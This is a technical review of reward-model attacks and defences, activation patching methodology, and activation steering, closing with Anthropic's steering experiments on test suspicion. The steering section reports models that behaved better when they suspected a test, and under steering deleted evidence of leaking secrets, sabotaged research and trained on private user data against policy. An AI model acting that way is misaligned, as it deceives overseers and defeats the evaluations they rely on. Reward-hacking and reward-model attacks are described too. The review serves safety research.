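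In the same simulation, they counted an attack as successful if the target rated a response above average while the 70-billion-parameter model rated it near the very bottom. Adv-RM succeeded on every test prompt. When they ran ordinary RLHF for three times as long as was best for quality, its responses met this standard on only 1.3% of prompts. This suggests that ordinary training rarely finds the worst errors a dedicated attack can find. Milder errors were more common. On 7.6% of prompts, the two reward models ranked a pair of responses in opposite orders.

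Adv-RM succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models, the largest of which has 340 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues classify its output as readable, unlike that of their own attack. This is broadly right, though some of the successful responses had no punctuation and others had random text in the middle. Adv-RM misses any response that both reward models overrate, because a high R₂ lowers the attacking model's reward. The attack by Zhang and colleagues needs only the target's score, so it can find such responses, but its training doesn't distinguish responses that the target overrates from ones that deserve a high score. In practice, anyone who reads the output can easily tell the difference.

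Bukharin and colleagues then paired each adversarial response with an ordinary one, labeled the ordinary one as better, added about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked, and RLHF could run for three times as many steps before the language model began to exploit the reward model. As with LENS, nobody compared the two responses in each new pair, but these responses are text, so a person could check the labels.

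### Defences in 2026

Zhang and colleagues did not test a defence, but they suggest retraining on the nonsense their method finds. Several groups have extended this kind of retraining to other failures. Pathmanathan and Huang, in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model's own scores to steer a language model towards responses that the reward model misjudges, which removes the need for a second reward model. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2026) applies the idea to models that check each step of a chain of reasoning. The main doubt is whether retraining protects against attacks the developers didn't think of. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* found that current forms of adversarial training often fail to generalize from one attack to another.

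*HARVE* (2026) changes the reward model without retraining it. The score is essentially w · h, where h is the last-layer activation and w is a vector of learned weights. The method compares good responses with ones that exploit known weaknesses, finds the directions in which their activations differ, and removes those directions from w. If w is (2, 1) and the exploit works by moving h along (0, 1), the new w is (2, 0), and moving h in that direction no longer raises the score. In tests on 1,203 pairs of responses covering 13 kinds of exploit, resistance to the exploits improved across eight reward models, with little loss of general ability. The edit needs examples of the exploits in advance, so its success on those 13 kinds doesn't predict how well it would handle optimized nonsense.

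*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) adds a detector without changing the reward model. One model learns to exploit the reward model while the detector learns to recognize exploitation from the reward model's activations. During RLHF, the detector controls how much of the reward the language model receives. A detector trained on one type of task also caught exploitation on others.

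The length of a string's activations may be a simpler sign that it is nonsense. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, from 2025, attributes over-optimization mainly to large differences in these lengths. The score is a dot product, so doubling the length of h doubles the score. The paper proposes a training penalty that keeps the scores in each batch centred on zero. Measuring the length of h for a string that scores 43 would show whether an unusually long h explains the score.

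Ono and colleagues instead make RLHF more cautious. RLHF often samples a group of responses to each prompt and subtracts the group's average score from each response's score. The result is the response's advantage. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, so an error that flips the sign pushes training in the wrong direction. For each response, Ono and colleagues calculate the smallest change to w that would flip the sign:

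radius = |advantage| / ‖h − average h of the group‖

They then multiply the advantage by 1 − ε/radius. Suppose ε is 0.1 and a response has an advantage of 0.5. If its activation is 2 away from the group average, the radius is 0.25 and the response keeps 60% of its advantage. If its activation is 10 away, the radius is 0.05 and the multiplier is −1, so training makes the response less likely instead of more likely.

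The researchers also added noise to the reward model's input embeddings, producing vectors that no text would produce. Responses with a larger radius were more likely to keep the same sign under this noise, with a rank correlation of 0.67. They were also more likely to have the same sign under the larger reward model that stood in for human judgement. Here, the reward model's stability on artificial inputs was at least loosely related to its accuracy on real text.

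For the summarizer with a billion parameters, the method raised the win rate against human-written summaries from 21% with ordinary training to 60%. But for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, it reached 66%, about the same as ordinary training, while a competing method reached 78%.

The method would probably offer little protection against strings like those Zhang and colleagues found. Suppose a group contains seven good answers that each score 17.48 and one nonsense string that scores 43.78. The average is 20.77, so the nonsense has an advantage of 23 and each good answer has one of −3.3. Training would suppress all seven good answers. A large advantage also means a large radius unless the activation is extremely unusual, so the method would tend to treat the nonsense as reliable. Ono and colleagues acknowledge that one large error can flip the signs of the other responses in its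 group. Their method still needs the penalty for drifting, since at β = 0.001 the true reward collapsed with or without the method.

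## Interpretability experiments that overwrite activations

To find out how a reward model arrived at a score, researchers overwrite some of its activations while it runs and look at what changes. Overwriting them usually puts the model in a state that no text would produce.

### Changing one value and watching the output

Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* illustrates the logic of these experiments with a program that adds three numbers. The program adds the first two to get a sum, S1, then adds the third. For the list 1, 3, 5, S1 is 4 and the output is 9. For 4, 5, 6, S1 is 9 and the output is 15. If we run the program on the first list but overwrite S1 with the 9 from the second, the output becomes 9 + 5 = 14.

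Suppose we suspect that a neural network trained to add three numbers stores S1 in certain neurons. We can copy those neurons' values from the second run into the first. If the network then outputs 14, that supports the hypothesis.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes the same procedure in a language model. The experimenter runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", saves the activation of one component, and inserts it into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the model answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component seems to matter for recalling where landmarks are.

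Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that this reasoning relies on a counterfactual theory of causation, in which an effect depends on a cause if the effect would not have happened without the cause. If either of two components is enough to produce an answer, overwriting only one doesn't change the answer, so an experimenter who tests components one at a time will miss both causes. Some models also have backup components that become active only when another component stops working. An intervention with no effect is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use a component.

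Chains of causes are also difficult to interpret. Mueller borrows an example from the philosopher Ned Hall in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. Likewise, one component can affect a second, and the second can affect the output, without the first making any difference to the output.

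### Choosing the new value

Suppose a neuron has the value 8 on half of all texts and 12 on the other half. Setting it to zero puts it far outside its normal range. Setting it to its average, 10, gives a value within that range, but one the neuron never has. Copying a 12 into a run where it was 8 gives a value that is normal for this neuron, but the other neurons still have the values that go with 8.

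| New value | Where it comes from | How natural it is |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The experimenter sets it | Often far from normal, except for units that are usually zero |
| Average | The mean over many texts | Typical in size, but may match no real activation |
| Noise | Random numbers added to the model's own values | Less natural the more noise there is |
| Another run's value | The same component on another prompt | Natural alone, but usually not in combination with the rest |
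| Mean difference | The current activation plus the gap between two averages | Can overshoot the normal range |
| Learned subspace | Part of another run's activation and the rest of the current one | Each part is natural, but the combination often isn't |
| Sparse-autoencoder reconstruction | A sum of a few learned features that approximates the activation | Close to the original if the approximation is good |

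Mueller notes that researchers generally consider it unprincipled to set a unit's value to zero unless zero is its default. Zero is the default for features in a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set and leaves the rest at zero. Experimenters can insert the reconstruction unchanged or change a feature first. Grant and colleagues cite experiments that multiply a feature's value by as much as 15.

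Researchers were concerned about unnatural activation values before their paper. They credit Zhang and Nanda's 2024 study of patching practices with finding indirect evidence of the problem in the attention patterns of models whose inputs had Gaussian noise added.

Swapping a subspace means copying only certain directions of an activation. For a single direction v of length 1, the patched activation is

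patched = b + (v · a − v · b)v

where b is the current activation and a is the one from the other run. The result matches a along v and matches b in every other direction.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find such directions. It optimizes them so that each swap produces the output the experimenter's hypothesis predicts, and its score is the share of swaps that do. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes Boundless DAS, which also learns how many directions to swap. Both methods optimize only for the predicted output, so they can find directions that produce it through a mechanism the model never normally uses.

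### Why swaps leave the natural region

Grant and colleagues show geometrically how combining two natural activations can give an unnatural one. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius r centred on (0, 0). The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), whose distance from the centre is √(r² + r²), or about 1.41r. The patched point is therefore 0.41r outside the disc. (The opposite choice gives (0, 0), the exact centre, so not every swap leaves the region.)

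They also prove which shapes avoid the problem. If no swap can leave a region, the region must contain every combination of the coordinate values that occur in it. Each value in such a combination belongs to some natural activation, so we can build the combination by starting with an activation that has the right first coordinate, copying in the second coordinate from another activation, then the third, and so on. None of these swaps leaves the region, so the finished combination must be inside it. A convex region, which has no dents or holes, must therefore be a box with its sides parallel to the axes.

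Real activations are unlikely to fill such a box. If two coordinates always rise together, the corners where one is high and the other low are empty, and a swap can land in them. The theorem shows only that some swap leaves the region, not how often this happens or how far outside the result lands.

### Measurements in Llama models

Grant and colleagues applied three common interventions to language models and compared the resulting activations with the natural ones each intervention was meant to imitate. They measured the difference as the Earth Mover's Distance between the two sets, minus a baseline distance between two sets of natural activations.

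The mean-difference test repeated an earlier experiment on how a model tracks which attribute belongs to which person or object. It used 100 contexts and four token positions in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and averaged the distance over all layers. The sparse autoencoder test compared 2,000 reconstructions with 2,000 natural activations from layer 25 of the same model. The Boundless DAS test used 1,000 patched activations from a task in which Alpaca, a model based on Llama, judges prices. In all three tests the distance was above the baseline, even though such interventions often produce the expected answers.

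These distances are hard to interpret. They have the same units as the activations, so they aren't comparable between layers whose activations differ in length. Grant and colleagues also found that the distance in the mean-difference test was smallest at layer 10, but that it did not always match how separate the two sets looked when plotted.

### Harmless divergence

An activation can move a long way without affecting anything that follows. In an example from Grant and colleagues, the next layer turns an activation (x, y) into (x − y, 2x − 2y), so adding the same number to both coordinates doesn't change the output. The activations (3, 1) and (103, 101) both give (2, 4), although they are about 141 units apart.

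Such a shift is harmless if the experiment is meant to support a claim about the layer's output, but not if the claim is about the separate contributions within the sum, because the first coordinate's contribution to the first output has risen from 3 to 103.

Divergence can also be harmless when it changes a feature the network uses. Suppose two features are usually high together or low together, and the network uses only the sign of the second. Natural activations might include (1, 1) and (5, 5). Copying the second feature from the low case into the high one gives (5, 1), which never occurs naturally, but the output is the same because the sign is still positive.

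Trained language models also seem to damp small disturbances. A LessWrong post, *finding features in transformers contrastive directions*, describes rotating early activations by increasing angles in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models and measuring the change near the last layer. Small rotations had little effect. Rotations towards a difference of means, such as from Python to Haskell, took effect at much smaller angles than rotations in random directions or towards sparse-autoencoder features, so two interventions that move an activation equally far can have very different effects.

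### Pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call a divergence pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output under the intervention. They constructed a small network in which this happens. Its activation has four numbers (a, b, c, d), which feed three units:

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, b − 0.5)

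unit 3 = max(0, a + b − c − d)

The score is the sum of the three units, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural activations. Subtracting the class B average from the class A average gives the difference vector (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), which the experimenter adds to the class B activations.

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
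| A2: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B1: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B2: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 + difference: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B2 + difference: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both interventions switch the answer to A, so an experimenter might conclude that the difference vector is the network's normal signal for class A. But B1 switches only because of unit 3, which is zero for every natural activation. The experiment appears to confirm a hypothesis about a mechanism that it never engaged. (Grant and colleagues write as if this were true of the whole intervention, but B2 switches through unit 1, which A1 also uses.)

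They then move the altered B1 to the nearest blend of real class A activations, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). This point scores 0, so the intervention no longer works. They take this to confirm that the unnatural part of the shift caused the original success. However, the network doesn't put this point in class A even though it is the exact average of A1 and A2. The same correction also makes the intervention fail on B2, where it had worked through a natural unit. Averaging activations to remove an artificial input can therefore create another one.

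A hidden pathway can also leave a change that doesn't show up until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a number k that represents the context. The class scores become

A = unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 × unit 3

B = 0.25

C = unit 3 + k − 1

For the altered B1, A and B both score 0.25, with ties going to A, and C scores k − 0.5. At k = 0.5 the network answers A, as the experimenter hoped. At k = 0.9, C scores 0.4 and wins, although without the intervention it can win only when k exceeds 1.25. An experimenter who tested only low values of k would think the intervention had worked and miss this side effect. Ruling out such dormant changes would require testing every context, so Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention diverges and testing it in varied contexts.

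### Training swaps to land near natural activations

Grant and colleagues propose adding a penalty to DAS. For each swap, they find natural activations that have the values the swap is supposed to create, and average them to get a target h*. In the addition example, a swap that should leave S1 at 9 and the third number at 5 has natural counterparts such as the activations for 4, 5, 5 and 3, 6, 5. If ĥ is the patched activation, the penalty is

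½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h*)

The first term is small when the two vectors are close together, and the second lowers the penalty when they point in the same direction. A weight sets how much the penalty counts compared with getting the right output.

In the Alpaca experiment, a small weight reduced the distance from natural activations without lowering the success rate. Grant and colleagues then tried a version that penalizes distance only along the directions that DAS swaps, using artificial data with ten classes arranged in a grid. Ordinary DAS gave a distance of 0.032 along the relevant directions and the right answer in 99.7% of swaps, compared with 0.007 and 99.9% when training with the penalty alone.

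The penalty also helped when they learned the directions on one group of classes and tested them on another. Across 30 training runs, those with a greater distance tended to have lower accuracy on the new classes, and distance explained 73% of the variation in accuracy. But the effect was small. In their regression, increasing the distance by 0.025, the gap between the two methods above, goes with a drop in accuracy of less than one percentage point. The runs also used different losses, so some other effect of the penalty could explain part of the correlation.

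The penalty requires the experimenter to know in advance which natural inputs correspond to each swap, and these inputs may be rare. In the Alpaca task, the dataset contained few of them, so Grant and colleagues had to generate an input for every swap. The penalty also discourages harmless divergence as much as the pernicious kind. Its target is an average, and the class A example shows that an average can itself be unnatural.

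### The dispute over subspace patching

Makelov and colleagues had already shown in 2023 how DAS could find a direction that gives the right output for the wrong reason. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is

0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3

Unit 3 varies with x and affects the output. Unit 1 also varies with x but is disconnected from the output. Unit 2 would affect the output but is dormant, because it is always zero.

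Suppose we run the network on x = 1, where the hidden activations are (1, 0, 1), and copy in values from a run on x = 5, where they are (5, 0, 5). Copying unit 3 gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. We can instead swap the component along the direction halfway between units 1 and 2, which is (1, 1, 0) scaled to length 1. The two runs differ along this direction because of unit 1, and the swap spreads the difference over both units, giving (3, 2, 1). The output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, even though unit 3 still has its old value. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

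They looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences that name two people, repeat one of the names and stop where the other belongs. In "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed some milk to", the missing word is "Mary". Earlier work had found that the model tracks whether the repeated name came first or second, and that certain attention heads pass this information on. The MLP layer after them, which processes each position separately, seemed to contribute little. This layer's hidden activation has 3,072 numbers, but the matrix that follows reduces them to 768, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation don't affect the layer's output.

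The researchers used DAS to find one direction in the MLP layer and another in the residual stream, the running total of the layers' outputs. They then swapped values between sentences with the names in opposite orders. The table shows how much each swap reduced the correct name's lead over the wrong one, measured in log-odds. A reduction above 100% means the wrong name is ahead on average.

| Swapped values | Reduction in lead | Answers switched |
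|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Learned MLP direction, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Learned residual direction, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the MLP direction that cannot affect the layer's output, most of the direction's effect vanished, as expected from the toy network. The residual direction kept nearly all of its effect, and they consider it a faithful representation of the name's position. They do not reject subspace patching in general.

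Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion" and regard these directions as real facts about distributed representations. They also argue that removing the disconnected part is a bad test, because even unit 3, the toy network's genuine route, fails it. When they swap using only the part of unit 3's direction that affects the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2), the output moves from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the full change from 1 to 5.

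This result depends on leaving the vector shorter than length 1. Makelov and colleagues define the test as a swap along the whole line that the vector spans, so the vector has to be rescaled to length 1 first. The swap then gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so unit 3 passes. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling should make the discrepancy larger, but here it removes the discrepancy. The same happens for the illusory direction, because this network has only one output and so only one direction affects it. The toy network therefore can't be used to check whether the test detects illusions, though it does show how one can arise.

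The reply's other objections are about the experiments. Wu and colleagues regard switching 4.2% of answers as a failed search, and report success rates of around 85% in their own work on Alpaca. They add that a large reduction in the lead can mean very little. If the probability of the right answer falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the lead has halved but the answer hasn't changed. In GPT-2, though, the average lead was 3.5, or odds of about 33 to 1, and removing 46.7% of it cuts the odds to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that an effect of this size matters because models often spread a signal over several components. Wu and colleagues also criticize Makelov and colleagues' second experiment, on recalling facts, for training each direction on a single pair of facts without testing it on others. This criticism is fair, since a direction fitted to one pair may not show anything about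 how the model recalls facts in general.

The whole-layer swap may be the most informative result in the table. It inserts an activation that the MLP layer really computes on the other sentence. If the model normally relied on this layer for which name came first, the swap should have moved the answer towards the other name, but it moved the answer slightly the other way. Swapping along the learned direction moves the answer towards the other name only when the rest of the layer's activation is left unchanged. Two signals in the layer could be cancelling each other, but Makelov and colleagues think it implausible that this happens in as many layers as the illusion seems to occur in.

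Wu and colleagues also say that interchange interventions stay among natural activations "by construction", which is true of swapping a whole activation at one position but not of swapping part of one. In the toy network, every natural activation has the form (x, 0, x), so even swapping unit 3 produces an unnatural one, (1, 0, 5). Grant and colleagues' measurements in Alpaca contradict the claim for a real language model. Christopher Potts is an author of both papers.

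### Searching for hidden pathways in 2026

Liu and Chen tested how readily DAS exploits hidden pathways by planting some in models of up to 7 billion parameters. In the task about choosing "he" or "she", when the planted pathways drove later neurons outside their normal ranges, they supplied more than half of the answer's lead in 81 to 100% of DAS's successes. When Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions that actually carry the information, it still succeeded, mostly through the planted pathways. Because they had made these pathways strong, the results show what an optimizer does when a shortcut exists, not how common such shortcuts are.

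Liu and Chen looked at later layers because distance from natural activations had failed to identify these cases. They record the range of each later neuron's activations in natural runs that give the same answer, then repeat the intervention with every later neuron held within its range. For example, if a neuron is normally between 0 and 2 when the model answers "he", and the intervention pushes it to 7, the method limits it to 2. If the lead for "he" collapses under these limits, the intervention depended on abnormal activity.

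The method separated sound successes from misleading ones with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 on pathways that pushed single neurons out of range. It did much worse when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, with an AUROC of 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. First moving the later activations towards nearby natural ones raised the AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.85 in most cases, but it was 0.48 for the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B.

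In GPT-2 and Pythia models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successes depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for subject–verb agreement when DAS could not use the genuine directions. This restriction forces DAS to find another route, so 30% is not an estimate for ordinary patching. The low figures for GPT-2 and Pythia suggest that this kind of hidden pathway is rare in them, but the check can miss unnatural combinations of activations that are each within their normal range.

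Liu and Chen also tried to prevent the problem by penalizing DAS for unnatural activity in later layers. In GPT-2, the penalty cut the share of successes that relied mainly on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%, so it can steer the search towards the natural mechanism when that mechanism is available. When they barred DAS from the genuine directions, the search should have failed, but it still produced false successes despite the penalty.

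### What a successful intervention establishes

In a talk on their paper, Grant and colleagues distinguish between claiming to have found "a computational pathway" for a behaviour and claiming to have found "the computational pathway". A successful intervention supports the weaker claim, that this change to the activations can cause the behaviour, which may be enough for someone who wants to control a model. Showing that the model normally produces the behaviour this way requires further evidence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) therefore goes too far when it describes activation patching as a step from speculation to "rigorous causal proof".

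Some researchers now check whether their interventions keep activations within normal variation. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compared the shifts from steering, patching and noise in Gemma 3 with natural variation over 3,000 trials. At two neighbouring token positions, the interventions moved the activations by similar amounts but had very different effects on the model's stated confidence, so general disruption probably doesn't explain the effects. They could still come from a hidden pathway that depends on one of the positions, since Liu and Chen's misleading interventions did not stand out by how far they moved the activations either.

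Automatic checks can give false alarms. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, flags a patched activation if its Mahalanobis distance from natural ones is above 2. For roughly Gaussian data in 64 dimensions, a natural activation typically has a distance of about 8, so without some rescaling the library would flag nearly everything. It labels a flagged patch pernicious if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in scores, but a sound intervention on an important component would also have a large effect. The paper credits Grant and colleagues with finding that a sizeable share of large patching effects are spurious, but they did not measure this.

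*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining several tests. Patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, a simpler replacement circuit should preserve it, and the effect should hold on new examples. Passing several of these tests can still be misleading if they all use the same direction. In the toy network, swapping along the illusory direction works for every input. Removing that direction from the activation (x, 0, x) leaves (x/2, −x/2, x), and the output falls to zero, so the direction also passes an ablation test. Setting units 1 and 2 to zero leaves the output at x, which shows that the network was not using them.

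## Steering as a safety test and as a training method

Steering also overwrites activations, but people often use it to change what a model writes rather than to explain how the model works. Developers have used it to test models before release and to stop them from learning bad traits during training.

### Extracting and applying a vector

A steering vector is typically the difference between a model's mean activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. Researchers take these activations from one layer, usually at the last token. Subtracting one mean from the other cancels out whatever the two sets have in common.

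Suppose two harmful requests give the activations (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two harmless ones give (1, 2) and (1, 0). The means are (4, 2) and (1, 1), and subtracting the second from the first gives the steering vector (3, 1). If the first coordinate represents harm and the second represents prompt length, the vector also includes a length component, because the harmful requests happened to be longer. Larger and better matched sets of requests reduce such unintended components.

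A negative steering strength λ suppresses the property instead of adding it. Choosing the layer takes some trial and error. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) found that steering typically worked at only one or a few layers and had no clear effect in some models, such as Phi-4-mini.

A larger λ strengthens the trait because later layers receive more of the steering vector. But those layers first rescale their input to a standard size, so a longer vector shrinks everything else in the input. If the original activation has length 1 and the added vector has length λ and is at right angles to it, rescaling shrinks the original to 1/√(1 + λ²) of its previous size. That is 89% at λ = 0.5, 71% at λ = 1, 45% at λ = 2 and 20% at λ = 5. What the model had computed about the text so far therefore shrinks relative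 to a vector that is the same at every position, which may be why heavily steered text tends to repeat itself.

### Pulling steered activations back

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* that a steering vector often has to be as long as the activation itself, or longer. To limit the damage this causes, they trained a diffusion model on a billion activations from web text. By learning to remove random noise from activations, the model learns what natural ones look like. They mix a steered activation half and half with noise, then use the diffusion model to denoise the mixture in 20 steps.

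By a rough calculation that is not in the paper, the clean-up preserves most of a shift along directions where natural activations vary a lot and removes most of it where they hardly vary. Suppose natural activations follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ along some direction, in units where the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A perfect diffusion model then keeps, on average, a fraction σ/√(σ² + 1) of any shift along that direction, which is 95% when σ is 3 and 10% when σ is 0.1.

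Luo and colleagues tested three kinds of steering in Llama models with 8 billion parameters. The table compares steering strengths that gave equal or similar fluency with and without the clean-up. The first two rows give strength as a multiple of the average activation's length, and the last row gives it as a multiple of the steering vector.

| Steering towards | Fluency | Strength without clean-up | Strength with clean-up |
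|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 2.6 for both (negative log-likelihood, lower is better) | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 0.56 without and 0.65 with, out of 2 | 0.8 | 0.87 |
| An "evil" persona | 34 for both, out of 100 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The clean-up undoes part of the shift, so steering more strongly doesn't necessarily produce more of the trait. But at the same fluency, another language model scored the cleaned-up outputs higher for the intended persona or feature than those from plain steering. In one sentiment example, plain steering produced "I was a very good student" three times in a row, while the cleaned-up version was a normal sentence about a favourite story. The evil persona's text was still poor, scoring 34 out of 100.

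These results suggest that some of the off-manifold shift makes the text worse without contributing to the trait. The cleaned-up activations may still not be fully natural. Luo and colleagues describe their diffusion model's samples as nearly indistinguishable from real activations, but the samples were 5.93 from real activations on a measure that compares the means and spreads of two sets. Two sets of real activations were 2.60 apart. The method also cleans each position separately, so each activation could look natural while the combination across positions does not. Liu and Chen's checks often missed this kind of case.

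### Steering along a curve

A researcher can steer along a path that stays near natural activations instead of repairing a steered activation afterward. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. For days of the week, the curve formed a loop.

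If the seven days were evenly spaced on a circle, a straight line from Tuesday to Friday would pass less than a quarter of the radius from the centre, where no day lies. The curved path goes through Wednesday and Thursday, and so did the model's answers under curved steering. Under straight steering, the answers jumped between days that aren't neighbours. Near the middle of some straight paths, the combined probability of unrelated words was higher than that of any single answer.

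The researchers also compared the differences between the model's normal answers with the distances between activations. The table shows the correlations for distances measured along the fitted curve and in a straight line.

| Answers | Number of values | Curved distance | Straight distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 7 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 12 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 22 | 0.999 | 0.71 |
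| Ages | 91 | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Fitting such a curve requires labeled answers and a decision about whether they form a loop or a line. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) removed both requirements by training a network to map activations to points whose distances match the differences between the model's outputs. This training needs only a list of the possible answer words. The resulting paths reached the intended answer on all four tasks and gave it 1.4 to 5.7 times the probability that the better of the two older methods did. The answers along the paths were 12 times closer to natural ones for weekdays and 2.4 times closer for months, but further away for letters and ages.

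Curved and straight paths in these experiments end at the same activation, so the choice between them matters only when steering stops partway. People often stop partway because they tune λ to get a moderate effect. It is less clear whether traits such as honesty have a curve worth following, because they have no natural order like the days of the week. *Curveball Steering* (2026) examined traits including power-seeking and humour in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Its method helped most where the activations were highly curved, and behavioural traits such as power-seeking gained more than styles such as humour.

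### Suppressing the suspicion of a test

Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, and a model that behaves well only when it suspects one would pass a safety evaluation and misbehave afterwards. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an attempt to measure this by steering. Researchers made some vectors from pairs of contrasting statements, such as one that the assistant is talking with a user and one that it is in a simulated test. They took others from sparse-autoencoder features, such as one for "fake or suspicious content". They suppressed each vector and counted the model's misaligned actions.

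In one scenario, the model works for a company, has been leaking the company's techniques to students, and gets a chance to delete the evidence before an inspection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally refused at length. When Anthropic suppressed a vector associated with being tested, the model carried out its routine tasks and then deleted the files. Its normal refusal had not mentioned a test, so Anthropic takes the change as suggestive evidence that the model had suspected one without saying so.

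Across scenarios of this kind, one vector raised the rate of misaligned actions to 8%, according to Mishra and colleagues. The older Claude Sonnet 4 had a rate of about 11% without steering. Results on other tests varied:

- In 50 scenarios that tempted the model to sabotage research, Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion every time and never misbehaved. Suppressing the suspicion led to misbehaviour in one or a few of the 50. Claude Sonnet 4's rate was over 40%.
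- In scenarios about financial crime, it voiced suspicion 10% of the time and never misbehaved, with or without steering.

The sabotage result is weak evidence on its own. Three scenarios changed, all for the worse, but that would happen about one time in eight even if steering had no systematic effect.

### Is it the suspicion or the damage?

These results may mean that the model behaves worse when it doesn't suspect a test. Or they may mean that pushing activations far enough in any direction damages the model's judgement. Anthropic itself raises the second possibility for the deleted files, because the steered model deleted them without reasoning aloud about it, which is unusual when the model misbehaves without steering.

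The most direct control for general damage to the model is to steer it in random directions at the same strength. Anthropic did this with random sparse-autoencoder features in longer conversations, where an automated auditor tried to draw out bad behaviour, working from 50 starting instructions. The strongest effects of the suspicion vectors clearly exceeded those of the random features, so general damage can't account for them.

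Comparisons with random vectors can't rule out a third explanation, that the steering vectors contain something besides suspicion. If a vector contained both "this is a test" and "behave ethically", suppressing it would weaken both, and suppressing a random vector would not. Anthropic considers this unlikely because the contrasting statements don't mention good or bad behaviour, but can't exclude it. This makes one transcript from the audits hard to interpret. With the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, the model trained on private user data while writing that this violated the stated policy. It understood the rule, but the transcript doesn't show whether it broke the rule because it was no longer suspicious or because it no longer cared about behaving ethically.

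Evidence from unsteered runs avoids the problem of damage from steering. Anthropic sampled 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model and found that the suspicion features were less active when it misbehaved, even among responses that never mentioned a test. The relationship was weak, and it could come from the prompts, since a scenario that looks fake may differ from a realistic one in other ways.

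The financial-crime result fits the first reading slightly better. If steering damaged the model's judgement, the damage should show up there too, whereas the model had voiced little suspicion there for steering to remove. Suspicion probably suppressed some misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Misbehaviour rates under steering are still a poor estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use, because they depend on the vector and its strength. An earlier version of the model reacted more strongly to the same vectors and in some cases misbehaved more than Claude Sonnet 4, which suggests that later training improved its conduct and not only its ability to spot a test.

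Two further tests would help. The first is to rewrite a scenario to make it more realistic, which removes the model's suspicion that it is being tested using only changes to the text. Anthropic concludes that its results strongly suggest evaluations need to be more realistic. The second is to train a model to act differently under evaluation, as Hua describes doing in *Tim Hua's Shortform*. Researchers then know in advance that a good steering vector should restore the behaviour the model shows outside tests.

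Anthropic has repeated the steering test on later models. For Claude Opus 4.6, it found "modest increases" in some forms of misbehaviour, as quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*. *Evaluation Awareness* summarizes the April 2026 results for Claude Mythos Preview, where steering made the model cooperate more with misuse and harmful instructions but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. If steering damages refusals, the damage would show up first in misuse, so these results are more reassuring about the model than about the method.

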